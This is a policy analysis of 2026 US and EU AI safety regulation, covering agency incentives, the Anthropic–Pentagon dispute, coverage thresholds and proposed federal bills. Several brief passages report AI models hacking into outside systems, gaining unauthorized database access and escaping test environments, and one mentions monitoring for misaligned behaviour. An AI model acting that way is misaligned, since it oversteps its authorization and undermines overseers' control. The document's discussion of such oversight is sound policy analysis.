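Officials have incentives apart from the aims in their mandates. Drug approval is the classic example. An agency can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one, and it is more likely to be blamed for the first. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified and their families can appear before Congress, while patients who die because a good drug came a year too late usually never learn that it could have saved them.

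Suppose a drug has a probability p of being harmful. If it is harmful, it will kill 2,000 people before the agency withdraws it. If it is good, it will save 500 lives a year. The agency can approve it now or demand another year of trials, which would reveal any harm in time. (These are invented numbers.) The expected deaths are:

approve now: p × 2,000

wait a year: (1 − p) × 500

Approving now leads to fewer expected deaths than waiting if p is below 500 ÷ 2,500, or 20%. At p = 10%, approving leads to 200 expected deaths and waiting leads to 450, so the agency should approve.

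Now suppose officials get the full blame for deaths from a bad approval but only a tenth of the blame for deaths from delay. They would then count waiting as a loss of 45 lives and approving as a loss of 200, so they wait, and 250 more people die than if they had approved. They will approve only if p is below about 2.4%.

The officials ignore most of the harm from delay, much as the firm that released its model too soon ignored most of the harm from an accident.

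Cases from drug regulation fit this pattern. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. Officials seem rarely to receive such honors for approving something quickly. But the pattern can change when the people harmed by delay organize. AIDS patients and their supporters protested outside the agency's headquarters in 1988, and over the following years the agency opened faster routes to approval.

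AI differs from the drug example because withdrawing a drug stops most of the harm, but a developer can't recall model weights that have been published or stolen. If the possible harm were 50,000 deaths instead of 2,000, even officials who weighed both errors fairly should wait whenever p was above 1%, so caution doesn't necessarily show that a regulator is biased. AI also has no equivalent of the large clinical trial, so nobody can promise that another year of testing would reveal the danger.

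Delay also has much more visible losers in AI, because developers and their investors know exactly what they are waiting for. Investment in data centers was speeding up the American economy and lifting the stock market in 2026, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), another Associated Press report. An elected politician could expect much more blame for ending the boom than for a disaster that might come after the next election, or never.

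No American statute requires an agency to approve a frontier model before release, as an official must for a new drug. If an AI model causes a disaster, no official will be responsible for having approved it, and legislators have little reason to take on that responsibility before a disaster happens. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii told reporters the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the November election, and otherwise take up the issue afterwards.

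A government may do too little for years and then too much in a hurry after an accident. Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, within months of the thalidomide scandal. Anyone drafting an AI safety requirement has reason to finish a careful text before an accident, because the government may write a worse one in the week after it.

The effect of a small budget on officials is harder to predict. An agency that can't afford its own tests may demand long delays because it has no other way to reduce its uncertainty, or it may accept the company's results because it has no evidence to check them against. CAISSI cannot impose a delay, so it can only accept the company's results or say nothing.

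### When the customer wants fewer limits

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon reversed the usual roles by seeking fewer restrictions on AI use than the company wanted. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. These dates come from the federal appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

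The Pentagon could have bought another model, but on March 3 Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. President Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. So far, Anthropic has won one case and lost the other.

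In California, federal judge Rita Lin suspended the first set of measures on March 26. The government appealed, but by April 3 the agency that handles much federal purchasing was restoring Anthropic's technology to its earlier status, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a chronology by the law firm Wiley (Wiley Connect). On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic and blocked the measures permanently. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that the government may reject a supplier's terms, but may not use other powers to punish the supplier for refusing the government's terms.

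The appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25 under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. It voted two to one to let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

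On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the defense ban stands, and the wider campaign against the company is blocked.

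Each side has a serious argument about who should decide. Elected governments, unlike Anthropic's executives, are accountable for the conduct of war. Commanders also have reason to worry that a supplier might restrict its product during an operation. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is old or doesn't cover the use, and the government that wants the use is often the first to decide whether it is lawful.

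Safety laws do little to fill this gap because they largely exclude the government's own activities. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. California's SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. So the only AI-specific limits at stake in this dispute were the ones a private company had put in its contract.

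### Companies that ask for rules

In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for more government oversight of AI. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" and said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

On September 29, Trump and technology executives including Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord acknowledges that these steps might one day become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Asked why the public should trust the companies to police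 themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," Roll Call reported. By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

That same day Warner asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative. His bill would have

- created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable technical standards;
- given the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release;
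- required developers to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked it. He said that it gave the board and the department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for independent judges, and that federal standards must also address the patchwork of state laws. His worry about concentrated power deserves attention because the board would have belonged to the same department as CAISSI, and CAISSI's history shows how easily an administration can redirect such a body.

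The administration also had arguments for self-policing. Developers know their models better than officials do, and a detailed rule could be out of date within months. Trump and Cruz added that the United States was in a race with China. According to NPR, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

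But a voluntary promise does little to change the incentives. In the earlier race between two firms, cheating was worth $1.35 billion, and moral disapproval is a weak deterrent against a gain that large. The outside auditors are the most useful part of the accord, because a firm willing to wait for its rival needs to know whether the rival is also waiting. How much the auditors help will depend on what they are allowed to see and whom they can tell.

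The executives' request for rules does not prove that they are cautious either. A binding rule would hold back their rivals, and they risked little by asking for one while the president firmly opposed it. OpenAI did halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting. The delay was a real sacrifice, though it came just after several embarrassing incidents in which AI models had hacked into other organizations' systems. Support for a particular bill, with its deadlines and penalties, would be better evidence of a company's caution than support for regulation in general.

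The government still tends to be more cautious than AI developers about the timing of releases. Warner wanted 45 days, and no developer offered that much in the accord. On military use, however, the government demanded fewer limits than the company would accept. The government also has no single position. Trump promised never to stifle the technology, but his administration had used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing before release.

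Anyone drafting a safety requirement has to consider the interests of the particular office that will hold a power under it. An office that buys AI, promotes the industry or faces an election may want an exception most. If that office can also grant the exception, the requirement will be weakest where the government wants to move quickly.

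## Choosing whom to cover and who sets the standard

Drafters of a safety requirement must decide which companies it binds and who determines how safe a model must be. Governments and developers disagree about both, but governments don't always favor the stricter rule. In 2026 Anthropic proposed binding companies that California's law leaves out, while the White House said it wanted no licensing system but then forced two models off the market.

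### Computation, revenue and research spending

Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can work out before training whether it will cross a threshold. The cost of reaching the threshold gives a drafter some idea of who will cross it. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. (These are round, assumed figures.) A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

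10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and costs about $139 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a start-up or a group of universities might afford. A legislature that picks the lower figure but wants to spare such organizations needs a second test, and drafters have mostly used money for it.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply and, roughly, how widely people use its products. But a revenue test could miss a new company that trains a very capable model and uses it internally for a year before selling anything. A test based on research spending would cover that company, though accountants have some freedom in deciding what counts as AI research.

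California's SB 53 uses computation and revenue. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals written mainly for the US federal government, which adds research spending:

SB 53: more than 10²⁶ operations, and total revenue above $500 million

Anthropic: more than 10²⁵ operations, and either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year

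Here is how three invented developers fare.

| | Alder, a start-up | Birch, an industrial group | Cedar, an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Total revenue | $50 million | $30 billion | $2 billion |
| AI revenue | $50 million | $100 million | $2 billion |
| AI research spending | $3 billion | $800 million | $900 million |
| SB 53's heaviest duties | Escapes | Covered | Escapes |
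| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Escapes | Covered |

Alder may have the most dangerous model of the three, but SB 53 does not require it to write or follow a safety framework until its sales grow. Alder still has some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, that apply to every developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

Anthropic's test does not cover Birch because it counts only what a company earns from AI. SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, including that of its affiliates, so Birch's steel sales help bring it under the law. A drafter who wanted to cover all three companies could use Anthropic's computation threshold and spending test but count total revenue, as California does.

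Cedar sells $2 billion of AI a year and is exempt from SB 53 only because it trains its models efficiently. If its sales fell to $400 million, Anthropic's test would not cover it either. The EU's presumption would still apply because it depends only on computation.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in where these thresholds are set. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules in order to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds only partly support that charge. Anthropic exceeds every version of them, and it has raised the proposed revenue threshold to $500 million a year, which spares smaller rivals. An earlier proposal set it at about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Still, a rival that has just reached $500 million a year would have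 to pay for outside evaluators and a risk report every six months, which Anthropic could more easily afford because it took in $500 million every three days in the third quarter of 2026.

All these tests will become outdated. Anthropic expects that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. OpenAI has already asked for capability-based rules. But a company can't be sure whether such a rule applies until it has trained and tested the model, and it will usually be the first to know the result. Computation works better for deciding which models must be tested, and the test results can then determine which further duties apply.

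### When a weak rule falls on the wrong company

Regulators also choose which companies in the supply chain to cover. One company trains a general model, and another, such as a hospital supplier or a legal software firm, adapts it and sells the product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to show that regulating the second company can make the product less safe, even though that company knows how customers will use it.

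The model has two players. A generalist builds the technology and chooses how much to invest in its performance and its safety. A specialist then sees those choices and can invest more in either. The two share the revenue, and each pays for its own investment. Before they start, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them, and either player can withdraw if the business is no longer profitable for it.

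In the paper's simplest case, performance and safety don't affect each other's cost, so safety can be worked out separately. Let g be the safety level the generalist reaches and s the final level after the specialist's work. Customers pay s for the safety of the product, and the players split this equally. The cost of each player's contribution is its square, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones increasingly expensive:

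generalist's profit from safety = ½s − g²

specialist's profit from safety = ½s − (s − g)²

With no rule, the specialist adds safety until another unit would cost more than the ½ it brings in, which happens at s − g = 0.25. The generalist faces the same trade-off and also invests 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5, and each earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product, which already reaches 0.5, to reach at least 0.4, and puts this duty on the specialist alone. If the generalist invests nothing, the specialist must reach 0.4 by itself. The generalist then earns ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 and has no costs. That is more than 0.1875, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The specialist is left with 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, but stays in business because it still makes money on performance.

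The generalist makes this switch when the floor is above 0.375, because half the required level is then more than 0.1875. A floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A lower floor changes nothing, and a floor above 0.5 makes the product safer until it is so high that the specialist gives up.

| Floor on generalist | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Generalist's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
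|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | None | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, strong floors on both players double the level of safety and leave both with more money. The players could not have achieved this by promising each other to invest more, because the specialist moves last and would gain by cutting its share. The generalist would foresee this and cut its own share first. This is much the same problem as the race between two firms, except that here the firms are partners.

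Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this kind has some weak rule that backfires if costs are quadratic and both players would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. In their simulations, the effect persisted even when the players could renegotiate their shares of the revenue. It never appeared when the floor applied only to the generalist.

The model leaves out much that matters for frontier AI. It has no competing developers, treats safety as a single number, and assumes that firms always comply or leave the market. It also assumes that the specialist can't make the AI model less safe, although fine-tuning can weaken safeguards in practice. Most importantly, it assumes that customers pay for safety. They do pay for a medical product that makes fewer errors, but they pay little to lower the chance of a catastrophe among strangers. If they paid nothing, neither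 firm would invest in safety, so a weak rule couldn't reduce their investment. The favorable result in the last row would also disappear, because safety would only add to both firms' costs.

The theoretical model is therefore mainly a warning to people drafting rules for particular uses of AI, such as medicine or lending. The frontier laws put their main duties on the company that trains the AI, and the backfiring effect doesn't arise when duties fall there.

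### Letting developers write their own standard

California's SB 53 specifies what a safety framework must discuss but lets the developer decide what to promise. Two companies could therefore comply with very different promises. One might add safeguards as soon as a model gives a beginner some help with a biological weapon, while the other might wait until the model could guide that beginner through the whole process.

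The EU's Code of Practice gives companies less discretion. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the AI Act's duties. A signatory must examine four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached. It must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, allow a margin for error, and hold back or restrict the model if the risk is too high.

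The company still decides which risks are acceptable, but it has to justify that decision to the AI Office, which has stronger powers than any California agency.

The best-developed argument for leaving developers this freedom comes from California. An expert group convened by Governor Newsom set out a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, develops that approach into advice on implementing SB 53.

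The Carnegie report begins from an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 offers a way to act while still learning. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use the findings to write the next law.

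Recent events give this argument some support. As the report notes, in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A list of approved tests written in 2025 might well have missed how those models escaped their test environments. A company that controls its own procedures can change them within a week of such an incident.

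The obvious objection is that companies then assess themselves. A developer chooses the danger level, runs the test, interprets the score and decides whether to release a product in which it has invested heavily. Even an honest developer can get this wrong, because everyone at the company has a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation of an ambiguous result. Anthropic, which has worked under such a framework since 2023, now tells lawmakers that "self-assessment is not enough."

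Verification is supposed to answer the objection, but California has so far enacted more trust than verification. SB 53 makes a large developer describe how it uses outside assessors without requiring it to hire any. Ziosi and the other writers concede that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and that the law should not be the final chapter. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.)

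The argument from expertise is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Developers know best how to test a model, and a statute that fixed the test questions would be out of date almost immediately. But a company's engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, because that is not a technical question. A legislature could leave the testing methods to developers and still set the acceptable level of risk itself, or at least let a regulator reject a level that is too high.

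### Binding standards and the power to stop a release

By mid-2026 some developers were asking, at least on paper, for the government to have that kind of power. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, described politics as slow and argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that AI needed binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Axios quoted the essay as arguing that the release of models that fell short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed".

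The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic published with the essay, is more tentative. It recommends mandatory testing, outside evaluation and fines, but presents the power to stop a release as a set of options from which lawmakers could choose, perhaps starting with a lighter version. In the main option, a government agency reads the developer's published reports and the outside evaluator's review, and looks for one of four violations:

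- the developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists safeguards against abuse of this power. The agency might have to seek every remedy in court, or treat equally capable models alike. Under another safeguard, called "cabined discretion", it could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

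That last safeguard would take away much of that power. If government scientists tested a model and found that it could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, but the developer and its evaluator both concluded that the risk was low, the agency could not act on its scientists' finding. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. The developer also normally chooses the evaluator, though Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in the most important cases.

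There is a case for limiting the agency's discretion. Anthropic wrote this during its dispute with the Pentagon, and a government that can block any model it considers dangerous can also block the models of a company it dislikes. Court review and equal treatment address that worry more directly, because they let the agency use its own evidence but make it defend that evidence before a judge.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and government control over the pace of development. The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*.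 The speed limit would regulate work inside a company, which a rule on releases can miss completely. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

OpenAI's proposals have also become firmer, but they leave more doubt about who could block a release. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyzes the federal blueprint OpenAI published in June. The blueprint would write recent state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The government would have an evaluator, but it could not block a release.

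In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory requirements that included "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, monitoring for misaligned behavior, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Stanciuc (2026) remarked in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Depending on who decides whether a model has passed, a gate could be a real power to block deployment or another test that the developer marks itself.

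Congress produced several drafts over the same months. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 the two helped introduce the FRONTIER Act. That version would set national rules for risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

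By then OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a separate House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict a risky model. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a similar power and impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions, and courts usually decide afterwards what was reasonable. The duty can adapt to new dangers without new legislation, but companies get little guidance until the first cases are decided.

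By early December there were three bills that would have created a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who evaluates models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary blocks a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
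| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organizations | The regulator blocks a dangerous model |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to shift control of the standard away from developers. Models would have to meet government safety standards before a company could use them, even internally. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

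The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have to decide case by case what counts as dangerous, and developers would struggle to know in advance what they had to achieve. Senator Warner's blocked bill included enforceable standards and early government access to new models. Early access lets officials see a danger coming, but they need a separate power to stop it.

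The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028. Hiring evaluators and writing standards would take up much of that time, so a shorter deadline would not necessarily produce a working regulator sooner.

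None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a marked change from the June and September drafts. Preemption determines whether a federal standard is a minimum or a maximum. A weak federal rule that overrides state laws could leave the public with less protection than no federal rule at all. Anthropic holds that Congress should preempt state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals, and only on the specific subjects those rules cover. Developers reasonably object to having to satisfy many different state laws, but the three existing laws are so similar that the burden is still modest.

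The bills have better prospects than their predecessors because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that Democrats could pass a bill but that the White House might not welcome it. In early December, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor.

### Approval without a licensing law

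While Congress debated whether to give the government power to block models, the administration used an existing power. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, a narrower version of one he had abruptly pulled in May, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). The order asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release, and to help choose "trusted partners" who would get early access. Companies could refuse, and the order expressly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

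Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The controls formally barred only non-US citizens, but Anthropic withdrew the models altogether, presumably because an online service can't easily check every user's citizenship. It restored them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that these interventions amounted to a licensing system in practice.

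After an episode like the June withdrawal, a voluntary review stops being voluntary in practice, even if the government threatens no one. A rough calculation shows why. If a 30-day review stopped Anthropic's sales from growing at their mid-2026 pace, the company would lose about $0.3 billion. Two of its models were off the market for 19 days, in a quarter when it sold about $127 million a day. If those models had brought in half of those sales (an assumption, since the true share is not public), the withdrawal would have cost about $1.2 billion. A company in that position would therefore gain financially by submitting its next model for review if doing so removed more than a one-in-four chance of another withdrawal.

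On August 4 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle how the reviews would work. The companies agreed to a framework that the administration did not plan to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together its reported contents:

- It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk.
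- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.
- Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and officials from several agencies review it.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with limited access even for the company's own staff.

Someone familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A developer that was not at the briefing therefore could not tell whether its next model would qualify. The limit on staff access is the most interesting part because it would restrict internal deployment, which release rules usually do not cover.

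Smaller developers complained that only a handful of companies had heard the framework discussed, so the largest firms could influence rules that others would have to follow. They also objected that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appeared to be exempt. Some observers thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models with something like government approval, which could make open models harder to sell even if they were easier to release.

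The exemption for open models is also odd as safety policy. A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so review before release matters more for open models. The exemption also leaves out the strongest Chinese releases, which worry Washington most, although a voluntary American review would have had little influence over Chinese companies.

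Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules, said a rulebook that only the companies can read doesn't work. Trahan wanted oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The Information reported that in November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

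One advantage of the approach is that the administration could act within days, while the December bills had not passed either house. Secrecy is also reasonable for some of the material, since a published test for dangerous cyber skills would tell attackers what to try, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But those reasons apply to the test questions, not to the definition of a covered model, the deadline for a decision or the grounds for refusing a model. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether officials treat similar models alike. Doubts about equal treatment are hard to avoid in Anthropic's case, because the government was fighting the company in court over military contracts when it restricted the models.

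The voluntary accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described in September has begun to follow the same path. According to Hashim and colleagues, by early December a White House body called the SI Force had given the companies until December 31 to hire the outside auditors they had promised. No statute backs the deadline, but a company that remembers June may be reluctant to miss it.

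Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. Developers could be better off as a result, even though a licensing law sounds stricter than a voluntary review, provided the law included published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal. Officials would lose some freedom, because they would have to give a reason for stopping a model and would be answerable for the ones they approved.

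## Handling company influence on the text of a rule

Lawmakers rely on developers' knowledge when they write AI safety rules, and developers use the same conversations to ask for clauses that suit them. Lawmakers would write worse rules if they refused to talk to developers, so they should instead track where each clause came from and judge whether it also serves the public.

### Six routes into the text

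| Route | Example | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Company staff explain how a test works or help write papers that propose definitions | The papers, but not private briefings |
| Written comments | A company answers an agency's request for views | Usually everything |
| Draft text | A company gives a lawmaker's office ready-made clauses | Nothing, unless someone leaks them |
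| Lobbying | Paid representatives meet lawmakers and their aides | Total spending and general topics |
| Campaign money | A company or its executives fund a group that backs friendly candidates | Donors and amounts, often after a delay |
| Framing | Executives present AI mainly as a race with China, or mainly as a danger | The speeches, but not their effect |

Framing is the hardest of these forms of influence to trace because it happens before anyone drafts the rule. California's SB 53 is a mild example. The governor's expert group advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. The law accordingly does not count harm from information a model provides if much the same information is publicly available elsewhere. Developers like this framing, but independent experts recommended it too, so its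 presence in the law is weak evidence of who had influence.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen of them brought up agenda-setting, which means steering what officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals at the expense of others. The interviews can help a drafter decide which routes of influence to check, but they record only what 17 people had noticed or suspected and can't establish how much any route changed a law.

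### Lobbying and election spending

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, a political committee, planned to spend $125 million during the year on candidates who support lighter regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Both figures predate the midterm campaign, and the second is a plan, so the six-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to what each side eventually spent.

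Direct lobbying costs much less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million, but that covers all the subjects it lobbies on. These totals predate the 2026 fight over federal AI legislation.

Even the larger sums are small beside what a rule can cost. By the earlier estimate, a 60-day halt in growth would cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion in sales. A company facing that loss could spend $20 million against the rule and come out ahead if the money cut the chance of a delay by two percentage points:

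2% × $1.1 billion = $22 million

Anthropic gave its $20 million to the side that wants more rules. The donation fits its public position and also the interest of a company that would accept a delay if its rivals had to accept one too.

### What companies put in written comments

A federal agency planning a rule normally has to publish the proposal, invite comments and consider them. According to one theory of capture, companies win at this stage by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer.

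In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets, the files in which agencies collect comments on a proposal or a request for information. They started with 13,698 comments and were left with 2,664 after discarding those under two pages, mass-campaign letters and files without usable text. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 for finding citations, where 1 is perfect, when checked against documents the researchers had marked by hand.

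Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared commenters at equal comment length. Their model estimates that a business comment of typical length has about four citations. Multiplying that estimate by the researchers' ratios gives the other figures.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
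| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

In public comments, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did, while businesses relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work, and 38 organizations of several kinds produced more than half of all self-citations. This counts against the idea that companies capture AI rules through public comments alone.

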